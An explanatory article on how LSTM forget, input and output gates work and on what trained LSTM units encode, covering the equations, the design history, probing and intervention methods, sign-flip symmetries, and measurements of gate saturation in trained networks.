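# What LSTM gates do and what LSTM vectors encode: testing the usual account of the forget, input and output gates

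## What is inside an LSTM, and what are the two ways of explaining it?

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a stored state from each item to the next. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the design in 1997. By 2015 engineers were using it for speech recognition, machine translation, handwriting and image captioning, and most experiments on the inner workings of trained LSTMs date from the next five years. Self-attention, the mechanism inside transformers, has since become the dominant way to model long sequences. Researchers still study recurrent designs because, as *The RNN Homunculus* (Fan, Manolache and van Gemert, 2026) points out, the computation needed to run them grows only in proportion to sequence length. Newer relatives of the LSTM, such as xLSTM and minLSTM, still have gates.

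People usually explain an LSTM by what its parts are for. The forget gate erases the stored state, the input gate writes to it, and the output gate reveals it. This explanation follows from the equations, but it doesn't cover what a trained network keeps in the stored state, which we can learn only by measurement.

### Recurrent networks

A feed-forward network computes a fixed function: the same input gives the same output, whatever came before it. Staudemeyer and Rothstein Morris (2019), in *Understanding LSTM*, call this a static mapping. A recurrent network gets past the limit by taking its own earlier activations as an extra input. In the plainest version there is one state vector h, and each step computes

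```
hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)
```

where xₜ is the current input, hₜ₋₁ is the state from the step before, and W, U and b are numbers that training sets. The function tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A language model built this way takes in a word, updates h, and turns h into a probability for every possible next word.

Plain recurrent networks are hard to train over long time gaps. Training works backwards from an error and adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed. Each step back in time multiplies the error signal again, so the signal soon shrinks to almost nothing or grows very large. Staudemeyer and Rothstein Morris say that a plain recurrent network can learn across about ten steps, while an LSTM can learn across more than 1,000, depending on the complexity of the network.

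### The equations

An LSTM has two state vectors, c and h, and six lines of arithmetic per step. This is the form that current software implements, as PyTorch's *LSTM* documentation page sets it out, with the two bias vectors in each of the first four lines merged into one:

```
fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)       forget gate
iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)       input gate
oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)       output gate
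gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)    candidate
cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ              cell state
hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)                    hidden state
```

Here σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. In the first layer, xₜ represents the current word or character; in a higher layer, it is the hidden state of the layer below. Each W and U is a matrix of weights and each b is a vector of constants, all learned during training.

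A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector. The candidate g is a vector of proposed new values, between −1 and 1, which the input gate scales before the addition. PyTorch calls g the "cell gate", but it is not a gate in this sense. A unit is one coordinate of the layer, with its own cell value, hidden value, candidate value and three gate values.

The first four lines hold all of the layer's learned numbers. One English language model often studied in research on trained LSTMs has two layers of 650 units and 650-dimensional inputs. Each layer therefore has eight 650 by 650 matrices, which contain about 3.4 million weights in total.

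In this form of the LSTM, each step computes the hidden state h afresh from the cell state c and the output gate, so h is not a second store. The two are easy to confuse, partly because they have the same length and partly because of a common description of them. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning*, a 2026 paper, for example, describes c as the long-term memory and h as the short-term memory. The two states differ in where they are used. A unit's cell value enters only that unit's next cell update, whereas every gate and every candidate in the layer takes the whole of hₜ₋₁ as input. The next layer up also takes the whole hidden state as input.

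The cell value c and the hidden value h also differ in range. If a unit's forget gate, input gate and candidate all stay near 1, c grows by about 1 at every step and can reach 3, 5 or more. h cannot leave the range from −1 to 1. Since tanh(3) is 0.995 and tanh(5) is 0.9999, two clearly different cell values can look almost the same in h. If the output gate is at 0, h is 0 whatever the cell contains.

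### One unit through four steps

Take a single unit whose cell holds a leftover value of 0.6. The table runs it through four steps, with gate values rounded to exactly 0 or 1. (A real sigmoid only approaches those values, and a real candidate only approaches −1.)

| Step | f | i | g | o | c | h | Input, first reading | Input, second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | boys | opening quotation mark |
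| 2. Hold | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | near | N |
| 3. Hold | 1 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | −1 | 0 | the | o |
| 4. Expose | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | −1 | −0.76 | car | full stop |

At step 1 the new cell value is 0 × 0.6 + 1 × (−1) = −1, so the candidate replaces the leftover value. At step 2 it is 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0.4 = −1. The candidate has changed, but this has no effect because the input gate is at 0. Step 3 works the same way. At step 4 the cell value is still −1, but the output gate has opened, so the hidden value becomes tanh(−1), about −0.76. Until then, this unit sent 0 to the rest of the network.

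In the first of the two readings, the network is predicting words, and the input is part of "The boys near the car greet the guy". *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) used sentences of this type to test whether a model prefers the verb form that matches the subject. The unit's −1 stands for "the subject is plural". The noun nearest the verb is the singular "car", which here produces a candidate of 0.9, but the closed input gate keeps that candidate out. The output gate opens at "car" because the model has to predict "greet" at that step. Lakretz and colleagues worked out that a unit storing grammatical number would need essentially this schedule, and then found units in a trained network that roughly follow it.

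In the second reading, the network predicts single characters, and its input is a passage from a novel in which someone says "No." The same −1 now stands for "a quotation is open". It becomes visible after the full stop, when a closing quotation mark is a likely next character. This kind of unit exists too. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) shows cells from character-level LSTMs trained on *War and Peace* and on the Linux source code, including one that tracks quotations, in one case for around 230 characters.

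Every number in the table is the same under both readings. The readings differ in what makes the unit write, which is a plural noun in one network and a quotation mark in the other, and in the weights that carry the hidden value onward. Suppose the first network's output layer connects this unit to "greet" with a weight of −2 and to "greets" with a weight of +2. A hidden value of −0.76 then adds 1.52 to the score of "greet" and subtracts 1.52 from the score of "greets". The model exponentiates scores to get probabilities, so the odds of "greet" over "greets" rise by a factor of about 21. In the second network, the large weight would connect the unit to the closing quotation mark.

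The −1 has no meaning of its own, because the network could represent plural as +1 and behave identically. We can flip the sign of every weight and bias behind this unit's candidate, so that it writes +1 where it used to write −1, and then flip the sign of every weight that takes the unit's hidden value as input. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the altered network, started from a state of zero, gives exactly the same outputs as the original on every input.

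### The functional account and the content-level account

A functional account explains a component by the operation it performs, such as keeping, writing or exposing. A content-level account explains a vector, or one unit's value, by what it represents, such as the grammatical number of the subject. The two readings of the unit in the table have the same functional account but entirely different content-level accounts.

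The two accounts need different kinds of evidence, and algebra is enough for the functional one. Setting f = 1 and i = 0 in the fifth equation gives cₜ = cₜ₋₁ for any weights and any data, even in an untrained network with random weights. Christopher Olah's blog post *Understanding LSTM Networks* (2015), probably the best-known introduction to the subject, gives a functional account when it describes a forget-gate value of 1 as "completely keep this" and a 0 as "completely get rid of this".

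The algebra shows only that the unit holds its content if the gates take these values. We have to measure a trained network to find out whether its gates ever come near 0 or 1, and at which words. Fan and colleagues, who call the standard explanation "correct, but incomplete", make the related criticism that it takes useful gate values for granted, although the network has to learn those too.

A content-level account can't be derived from the equations alone, because content depends on the learned weights and the data they were learned from. An LSTM trained on temperature readings uses the same six equations as one trained on text, but none of its units will come to track plural subjects. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about neural networks in general in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research: "we specify how models learn, but not what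 they learn".

Introductions to the LSTM easily slip from one account into the other. Olah's post does so carefully, suggesting that "the cell state might include the gender of the present subject", where "might" marks an imagined example rather than a finding. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a current textbook, is less careful. It describes the product of the forget gate and the old cell state as "the important piece of information from the previous cell state". The equation specifies only the multiplication. The claim that the surviving part is the important one is about what the network learns in training, and it could be false in any given network.

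### Probes, ablation and intervention

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) uses two criteria that can support a content-level claim. Probes should find a simple map from the network's activations to the property in question, and interventions that change the activations should show that the representation plays a causal role in the output.

A probe, or diagnostic classifier, is a small model trained to predict a property from a network's internal activations, without changing the network. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, ran an LSTM language model over 1,000 sentences and recorded h, c, f, i and o in both layers. They labelled each recording with the number of the main verb and trained ten probes, one for each component in each layer. If a probe scores well on sentences it has not seen, the property is recoverable from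 that component. For the unit in the table, a probe of c could detect the plural at all four steps, while a probe of h could detect it only at the fourth.

A successful probe shows only that a property can be recovered from the network's vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several reasons for caution. Probes can extract a good deal even from random features, so a score needs to be compared with a baseline. A flexible probe can memorise its training examples; one check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much of its accuracy remains. The experimenter has to choose the property in advance, and a probe for "plural subject" may be detecting something correlated with it, such as a noun ending in s. Most importantly, the network may not use what the probe finds. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes recovered a property that did not help with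 the network's own task. A low score is not conclusive either, because the property may be there in a form too complicated for that probe.

Ablation means removing a component or holding it constant to see what the network loses. Researchers do this either in a trained network or in the architecture before training. The two methods test different things, because a network trained without a component can learn to do without it. In a trained network, researchers usually hold an activation at zero or at its average. For example, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that in a network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban, holding the forget gate at its average reduced performance by 2.66%, while doing the same to any other gate left the network unable to solve any level.

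A large loss in performance shows that the network, as trained, relies on the component, but not what the component represents. A small loss is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may hold the same information. When Lakretz and colleagues set units to zero one at a time, no single ablation did much harm on the easiest sentences, and they could still decode the subject's number from the rest of the network. Zero is also not always a neutral value. If a unit is at −1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, setting it to zero marks the subject as singular.

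An intervention is any deliberate change to a network's internal values while it runs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) includes as interventions both setting a neuron to zero and patching, which replaces a value with one recorded during a different run. Patching can distinguish between the two readings of the table. Suppose we record the unit's cell value during a run on "The boy near the car" and insert it during a run on "The boys near the car". If the −1 meant a plural subject, the network's preference should move from "greet" towards "greets". If the unit stores an open quotation, the patch should hardly affect the choice of verb.

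*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that an experiment can establish a representation's causal effect without settling its meaning. If the patch flips the verb, the unit could be storing either "the subject is plural" or "the coming verb has no s". To distinguish these, researchers would have to think of a further test, such as using sentences where "you" refers to one person but still takes "greet".

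*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many intervention methods push a network into internal states it does not reach naturally, where its responses may be misleading. A crude case would be setting the unit's cell value in the four-step example to +3, when it otherwise stays between −1 and 0.6.

The other warning is about a popular way of combining the methods, in which a researcher trains a probe, deletes the direction it uses, and takes the drop in the network's accuracy as a measure of how much the network needed the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small models of several architectures, including LSTMs, and checked whether the deletion removed the information. It usually didn't, and in 58 of 60 runs a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. Jiang gives the example of a network that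 writes the same value y twice, as (y, y). If the probe uses the first copy, deletion leaves (0, y), and a new probe can use the second. The network's accuracy will collapse if its later layers depend on the first copy and stay the same if they depend on the second, but either way the experiment hasn't tested whether the network needs y. Jiang proposes deleting directions until no linear probe beats chance, then comparing the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions.

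## Why are the gates named by role, and what do the equations guarantee?

Each gate is named after the problem its designers added it to solve. The input and output gates were part of the original 1997 design, and the forget gate came three years later.

### Two gates in 1997, a third in 2000

*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) begins by calculating why the error signal vanishes. At each step back through a unit's connection to itself, training multiplies the error by the connection's weight and by the slope of the unit's squashing function. The sigmoid's slope is never above 0.25, so any weight smaller than 4 gives a factor below 1. A factor of 0.9 leaves about 0.003% of the signal after 100 steps.

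The factor has to be exactly 1 for the error to persist over any distance. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber achieved this by removing the squashing function from the stored value and fixing the self-connection at 1. A unit built this way keeps its value as long as it receives no other input, and errors pass back through it unchanged. They named it the "constant error carrousel", and we now call it the cell.

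Other signals do have to reach the cell, and this causes two conflicts. Suppose a unit should store the first symbol of a sequence for use 100 steps later. An incoming weight has to let that symbol in and keep irrelevant later inputs out, so training pushes the weight in both directions. An outgoing weight has to deliver the stored value at the end without letting it disturb the rest of the network in the meantime. A weight is the same at every step, so it can't do both. A gate can, because its value changes from step to step. In the notation of the six equations, the 1997 design was

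```
cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)
```

with slightly different squashing functions. The input gate protects the cell from its inputs, and the output gate protects the rest of the network from the cell. Both gates also had a job in training. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber expected the output gate to learn which error signals to trap in the cell, and the input gate to learn when to release them.

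Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not think every network needed both input and output gates. In one task, strings from an artificial grammar repeated their second letter, T or P, just before the end. LSTMs with output gates failed in only 2 of 150 trials. Those without output gates did not learn quickly, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber attributed to the stored T or P disturbing the easier predictions in between. In another task, the network had to remember its first symbol for 100 steps. An LSTM with a single memory cell, an input gate and no output gate succeeded in every trial, after about 5,000 training sequences on average, while plain recurrent networks never succeeded.

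The same paper describes cells that store no memory. Early in training, a network can often reduce its error without storing information over time, and it then tends to use a cell as a constant offset for other units. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called this "abuse". Such a cell still follows its equations exactly, but it doesn't serve the purpose its designers intended.

In the 1997 design, the old value carries over in full at every step, so the cell value climbs if the candidates are mostly positive. If it grows by 0.1 per step, it reaches 5 after 50 steps, where the slope of tanh is about 0.0002 and hardly any error signal gets through. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber started the input gates nearly closed to limit this drift, and in their experiments they reset the network's activations after every sequence.

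A continuous stream of input has no marked ends at which to reset the cells. In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) tested the 1997 LSTM on continual versions of benchmark problems it had handled well. It failed, as did the other algorithms they tried. They then replaced each cell's fixed self-connection weight of 1 with a gate, so that the cell could "learn to reset itself at appropriate times". LSTMs with the new gate solved the continual problems easily.

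A forget gate that stays at a constant value f below 1 also limits how large the cell value can get. Starting from zero, the cell value can't exceed i/(1 − f) in size, which is at most 10 when f is 0.9. The equations don't impose such a limit on a trained network, however, because its forget gates can stay very close to 1.

The forget gate is named for the low end of its range. At 0 it forgets and at 1 it keeps, which is why some people call it the keep gate. Adding the forget gate also changed the input gate's role. In the 1997 paper, the network uses the input gate to choose "when to keep or override information", and closing it was enough to keep a value. Since 2000, keeping a value exactly has also required an open forget gate, although the input gate's equation has not changed.

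Soon afterwards, Graves, Eck and colleagues (2004) described the gates more neutrally in *Biologically Plausible Speech Recognition with LSTM Neural Nets*. They write that the input and output gates scale the cell's input and output, and that the forget gate scales its internal state, "for example by resetting it to 0 (making it forget)". In this description, forgetting is one of the things the forget gate can do.

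### What holds for any weights

The four-step example used three settings that have the same effect in every LSTM: f = 1 with i = 0 preserves the cell value exactly, f = 0 removes the old value, and o = 0 hides the cell at that step. Real gates only come close to these settings, and the small differences accumulate over many steps. A forget gate held at 0.99 leaves 37% of a stored value after 100 steps, and one held at 0.999 leaves 90%. Small leaks through the input gate also add up. If f = 1, i = 0.01 and the candidate stays at 1, the unit gains 1.0 over 100 steps, as much as from one write with i = 1.

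Applying the cell equation over and over, from a starting value of zero, gives another guarantee:

```
cₜ = Σₖ (fₖ₊₁ ⊙ fₖ₊₂ ⊙ … ⊙ fₜ) ⊙ iₖ ⊙ gₖ
```

The sum runs over all steps k up to the present, and for the latest step the product of forget gates is empty and counts as 1. The cell value is therefore a sum of the candidates so far, each scaled by the input gate at its own step and by every forget gate since. A forget gate multiplies a unit's whole accumulated value by one number, so it can't discard one stored item and keep another in the same unit.

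A unit that counts open brackets by adding 1 for each should subtract 1 when a bracket closes. A forget gate of 0.5 would correctly turn 2 into 1, but it would also turn 3 into 1.5. Writing −1 through the input gate gives the right answer for any count, so that is the natural way for this unit to remove something.

### Where the names mislead

The table starts each time from a stored value of 0.8 and applies one step of the cell equation.

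| f | i | g | New cell value | Forget gate | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | fully open | gone |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | half closed | unchanged |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | fully closed | unchanged |

In the first row, the input path erases the stored value while the forget gate is set to "keep". The 1997 LSTM had no forget gate, so this was the only way to bring a stored value back to zero.

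Cancelling a stored value by adding its opposite differs from a reset because the value to add depends on what the cell holds. Suppose the unit holds 0.8 for a plural subject and −0.8 for a singular one. Adding −0.8 gives 0 in the plural case and −1.6 in the singular case, so the two are as far apart as before. To clear the unit in both cases, the candidate would have to be −0.8 for plurals and 0.8 for singulars, so computing it would require the same information that is being removed. That information is available from the unit's hidden value, if the output gate was open at the previous step, or from another unit that holds it. A forget gate at 0 clears the cell whatever it contains. The name "forget gate" therefore reflects a real difference between the two paths, even if the erasing in a particular case happens through the other path.

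In the second row, the cell value hasn't changed, but half of it is new. If the old value had been 0.6, the result would have been 0.7, so a difference of 0.2 in the old value shrinks to 0.1 in the new one. More generally, with the gates and the candidate held fixed, a change of δ in the old value changes the new one by f × δ. A plot of the cell value would suggest perfect retention, while a plot of the forget gate would suggest that half the memory had been lost. The better summary depends on where the new 0.4 came from. If the network wrote it in response to a second plural noun, the cell still marks a plural, but half of its value now comes from a different noun.

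The match in the third row between the candidate and the value just lost can happen systematically. If the output gate was at 1 on the previous step, the hidden value was tanh(0.8), about 0.66. If the candidate's only input is the unit's own hidden value, with a weight of 1.65, the candidate is tanh(1.65 × 0.66), which is about 0.8. The same thing happens at the next step, and a stored −0.8 is maintained in the same way. The unit can therefore hold either value indefinitely with its forget gate shut.

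What has happened here is that the LSTM has turned into something simpler. If every forget gate is at 0 and every input and output gate is at 1, the six equations reduce to

```
hₜ = tanh(tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g))
```

This is a plain recurrent network with an extra tanh. Plain recurrent networks carry information forward, although they are hard to train to do so over long gaps. An open forget gate is therefore not necessary for memory, though it is sufficient when the input gate is closed.

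The name "output gate" is also misleading, because the gate affects more than the network's output. Every gate in the layer takes the previous hidden state as input, so opening one unit's output gate can change what another unit keeps. Suppose unit A holds 1.0 and unit B holds 0.8. B's forget gate has a bias of 3 and a weight of −8 from A's hidden value, and B's input gate is closed. While A's output gate is at 0, B's forget gate is σ(3), about 0.95, and B goes from 0.8 to 0.76. If A's output gate then opens to 1, A's hidden value becomes tanh(1.0), about 0.76. At the next step, B's forget gate is σ(3 − 6.1), about 0.04, and B drops to 0.03. An experimenter who forced A's output gate open to isolate A's contribution to the prediction would therefore also erase most of B's value.

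Hochreiter and Schmidhuber intended a gate to be able to use inputs from other memory cells when it controls access to its own cell. *Learning Precise Timing with LSTM Recurrent Networks* (2002) adds direct "peephole connections" from the cells to the gates, which the standard equations lack. With them, an LSTM learned to distinguish spikes spaced 49 steps apart from spikes spaced 50 steps apart. Peepholes also let a cell's gates receive its state when the output gate is closed.

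### Reversing the sign of a stored value

The sign flip described with the four-step example leaves every gate value and the network's output unchanged. The derivation assumes the standard equations without peepholes and an initial state of zero.

The flip negates the weights and bias that compute one unit's candidate, and every weight that multiplies the unit's hidden value. The weight from the unit's hidden value to its own candidate is in both groups, so its sign changes twice and it stays the same.

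The unit's cell and hidden values both start at 0, which is its own negative. Suppose that at some step the unit's cell and hidden values in the altered network are the negatives of the original ones, and everything else is the same. At the next step, each gate in the layer multiplies the unit's negated hidden value by a negated weight. The product is the same as before, so every gate value is unchanged, including the unit's own. The other units' candidates are unchanged for the same reason.

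The unit's own candidate does change. Call the sum inside its tanh z. In the altered network this sum is −z: the contributions from the input, the other units and the bias are negative because their weights are, and the contribution from the unit itself is negative because its hidden value is. The rest follows from tanh(−z) = −tanh(z):

```
g′ₜ = tanh(−z) = −gₜ
c′ₜ = fₜ(−cₜ₋₁) + iₜ(−gₜ) = −cₜ
h′ₜ = oₜ tanh(−cₜ) = −hₜ
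```

The pattern therefore holds at every step. The network's output is also unchanged, because the output weights from this unit have changed sign along with its hidden value. (If the starting state isn't zero, the unit's initial values have to be negated as well, and a network with peepholes needs its peephole weights from this cell negated too.)

Researchers know the same symmetry from simpler networks, and *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) uses it for those with a single hidden layer. The closest parallel in an LSTM comes from human pose estimation, where a mirrored input should produce a mirrored output. *Chirality Nets for Human Pose Regression* (2019) builds an LSTM whose gates keep their values when the relevant inputs change sign, while its cell changes sign with them. That design flips the sign of the inputs rather than the weights, but the arithmetic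 inside the cell is the same.

So when the original and altered networks read the same text, all their gate values are identical, even though one network stores −1 for a plural subject and the other stores +1. Each unit can be flipped separately, so a layer of 650 units has 2⁶⁵⁰ versions with the same outputs and gate values.

The flip shows that gate traces don't determine the stored value, although −1 and +1 encode the same content here. Gate traces don't determine what the value stands for either. In a one-layer LSTM where only the output layer uses a certain unit's hidden value, we can replace the unit's candidate weights with any others, so that it stores, say, whether a noun is animate instead of whether it is plural. No gate takes the unit's hidden value as input, so every gate value stays the same even though the predictions change.

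This matters most when researchers compare training runs. Unit 40 in one network has no particular relation to unit 40 in another, since the order of the units is as arbitrary as their signs. Averaging the cell values of unit 40 over several runs would therefore mostly cancel out real signals. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) lists what has to move together when LSTM units swap places: the matching rows of all eight weight matrices, the matching biases, and the matching columns of every matrix that multiplies the hidden state. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which studies when two networks' internal representations must agree, allows reorderings and sign flips when matching the hidden units of tanh networks. It adds that in a recurrent network, a match that holds over a long sequence must be the same at every step, because the network uses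 the same weights throughout.

### Why single units are a reasonable thing to study

Reordering and sign flips are symmetries that change a unit's label or reverse its scale without mixing it with other units. Some other networks also have symmetries that mix units. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a running vector called the residual stream. In theory, one could rotate this vector and adjust the weights to match, and the model would compute the same thing. A single coordinate of the stream would then be no more meaningful than any other direction.

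An LSTM's cell state can't be rotated onto new axes without changing the form of the equations, because the gates multiply it coordinate by coordinate. For example, suppose two units have values c₁ and c₂, and at one step the gates keep c₁ and drop c₂. On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same state has coordinates a = (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and b = (c₁ − c₂)/√2. Keeping c₁ and dropping c₂ then means replacing both a and b with (a + b)/2. No gate values can do this, since a gate on a can only multiply a and has no access to b.

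The exception is a pair of units whose forget gates always agree, because scaling both values by the same number has the same effect whichever axes are used. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber often grouped their 1997 memory cells in a similar way, letting several cells share one input gate and one output gate to make it easier to store an input spread over several numbers. The gates don't single out any axes within such a group.

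A plain recurrent network with tanh has preferred axes too, so gating isn't the only reason to look at single units. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) works out how a network's activation function determines which changes of axes it permits, and *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* (2024) shows that tanh permits only reorderings and sign flips. Gating also gives each unit its own times of writing, keeping and exposing, which an experimenter can compare with events in the text.

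There is also no direct path from one cell value to another. Unit 7's content can reach unit 12 only through the hidden state and then unit 12's candidate and input gate. *RotLSTM* (2021) adds a gate that rotates pairs of cell coordinates, and reports accuracy gains of about 20% over a standard LSTM on two tasks from bAbI, a set of simple question-answering exercises. The rotation can move content directly from one unit of a pair to the other between steps, so following a single unit over time would make less sense.

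The equations determine the axes, but each unit need not store one recognisable property. Training can spread information about whether the subject is singular or plural over 200 units, or put two unrelated properties into one unit. Training can also favour particular axes when the equations would allow any rotation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that individual coordinates of the residual stream stand out in practice. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the updates for each coordinate separately.

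Researchers are asking this question again about transformers, whose layers also contain neurons with preferred axes. In many current models, each of these neurons is the product of a gate and another value. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do.

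*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises about twentyfold. Even if each of these neurons had a clear meaning, an explanation of a single prediction would have to cover a great many of them.

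## Do trained gates open and close as their names suggest?

A gate can take any value between 0 and 1, so researchers have recorded the values gates take in trained networks. Some gates work much like switches, but many forget gates are easier to describe as setting a rate of decay.

### Counting open and closed gates

In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs of one, two and three layers to predict the next character in either *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) or the Linux source code (6.2 million). The one-layer versions had between 64 and 512 units. They then ran the networks on test text and measured the fraction of time each gate was left-saturated (below 0.1) or right-saturated (above 0.9).

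In the second and third layers, the gates were often close to 0 (shut) or 1 (open). Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time. None was below 0.1 almost all the time, so no unit discarded its old value at every character. No output gate stayed permanently open or shut, which fits the usual account that output gates control when a unit exposes its value.

In the first layer, however, gate values were between 0.1 and 0.9 most of the time in every model in the study. Karpathy and colleagues wrote that they struggled to explain this.

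The thresholds need careful interpretation because a forget gate's effect compounds over steps. If the gate stays at a constant value f and nothing new enters the cell, the fraction of a stored value left after k steps is fᵏ. The table gives this fraction for several values of f. The last column uses 230 steps, roughly the length of the longest quotation that Karpathy and colleagues show a cell tracking.

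| Forget value | Number inside the sigmoid | Steps until half is left | Left after 230 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | effectively nothing |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 6.6 | effectively nothing |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 69 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 693 | 79% |

Units whose forget gates count as open can therefore differ by a factor of 100 or more in how long they retain information. A gate just above 0.9 counts as right-saturated, but its unit loses half of what it holds in about seven characters, little more than a word. To keep half of a value across the whole quotation by the forget gate alone, f would have to average about 0.997. Karpathy and colleagues took their always-open forget gates as a sign of units that remember "for very long time periods". Some of these units may well do so, but the saturation count doesn't show which ones do and which forget within a couple of words.

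For a forget gate, the lower threshold is much safer than the upper one. If the gate stays at 0.1 or below, no more than 1% of the old value is left after two steps, so the difference between 0.1 and 0.01 hardly matters. The upper threshold is safer for an input gate, because small additions accumulate in the cell. An input gate at 0.1 counts as closed but can still add 10 to the cell over 100 steps. An output gate doesn't have this problem at either threshold, because its errors don't accumulate in the cell.

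### Training gates to be switches

In *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training*, Li, He and colleagues (2018) ran 10,000 sentence pairs through an LSTM that translated German into English and plotted its forget and input gate values. The values were spread across the range, with no concentration near 0 or 1, and Li and colleagues concluded that most of the gates were "ambiguous". The plots cover only the first layer of the decoder, the half of the network that writes the translation. The first layer is also where Karpathy and colleagues found diffuse gates in 2015, so the two studies agree on the layer they both examined. The plots don't show how gates in the higher layers behave.

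Li and colleagues then made half-open gates unreliable during training by adding random noise to the number inside the sigmoid of each forget and input gate. About nine times in ten, this noise is between −3 and 3. With noise in this range, the gate can be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.97 if the original number is 0, but stays above 0.96 if it is 6. To make a gate reliable, training therefore has to move the number far from zero, which puts the gate close to 0 or 1.

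The method worked without hurting performance. The translation network's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 31.0 to 31.95. A language model trained the same way also improved, with its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next word, falling from 57.3 to 56.1. The networks were also less sensitive to errors in their gate weights. When Li and colleagues rounded those weights coarsely, the ordinary translation network lost 2.35 BLEU points, while the new one lost 0.51.

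These tasks, then, don't need half-open forget and input gates. But ordinary LSTMs don't necessarily use their gates as switches, and the plots of the ordinary network suggest that its first layer did not. When Li and colleagues modified the training to push the output gate towards 0 and 1 as well, performance dropped. They suggest that the output gate needs finer gradations because the network makes its predictions from what the gate lets through.

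The new input gates ended up mostly near 1, while the forget gates split between 0 and 1. An input gate that is nearly always open doesn't select much. For a unit in this network to write nothing at some word, its candidate has to be near 0, so what gets written depends mainly on the candidate rather than the gate.

Some tasks require forget values very close to 1. In *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Gu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2019) trained 256-unit LSTMs to read ten digits followed by a long run of blanks, then repeat the digits in order. With sequences of length 500, an LSTM needs a forget value of about 0.9986 to keep half of a stored value by the forget gate alone. The standard LSTM started with forget values around 0.73, never learned large enough ones, and made no progress. Gu and colleagues say that designers first thought of gates as on-off mechanisms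 but that "in reality, this fails to happen".

To fix this, they started the forget gates at a wide spread of values and added a second gate that can adjust each one. With this second gate, a forget gate that reaches only 0.9 can have the effect of 0.99, which raises the half-life from 6.6 steps to 69. The modified LSTM solved the copying task, and its forget gates reached extreme values. On ordinary language modelling, where the useful information is much more recent, the same change improved perplexity only from 35.8 to 34.6. An LSTM can evidently predict text fairly well even if few of its gates behave like switches.

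### Averages over a layer

Two studies of speech averaged gates over all the units in a layer to see when they open and close. In *Investigating Gated Recurrent Networks for Speech Synthesis*, Wu and King (2016) trained an LSTM with 256 units to produce the acoustic features of a British man's voice, one 5-millisecond frame at a time. The average of the 256 forget gates at each frame clearly followed the boundaries between phonemes, the individual speech sounds.

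The average forget gate value peaked at the boundary between sounds and fell during the phoneme, so by this measure the layer kept most of its old state exactly when the sound changed. The name "forget gate" suggests the opposite, a dip at the boundary as the layer clears its memory for each new sound. In the translation network with nearly binary gates, the low forget averages did come mostly at conjunctions, punctuation and clause boundaries, so a boundary can go with more forgetting in one network and less in another.

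The network also didn't have to discover the phoneme boundaries. Its input was 601 features derived from the text, including the current phoneme, its neighbours and the position of the frame. Wu and King say this makes the match unsurprising.

They also compared each unit's cell value with the first acoustic feature the network had to produce. The best match was cell 120, with a correlation of 0.9. This suggests that a single cell can follow an output closely over time, although the best of 256 cells will look better than a typical one. The comparison measures what a cell holds and reveals little about how its gates behaved.

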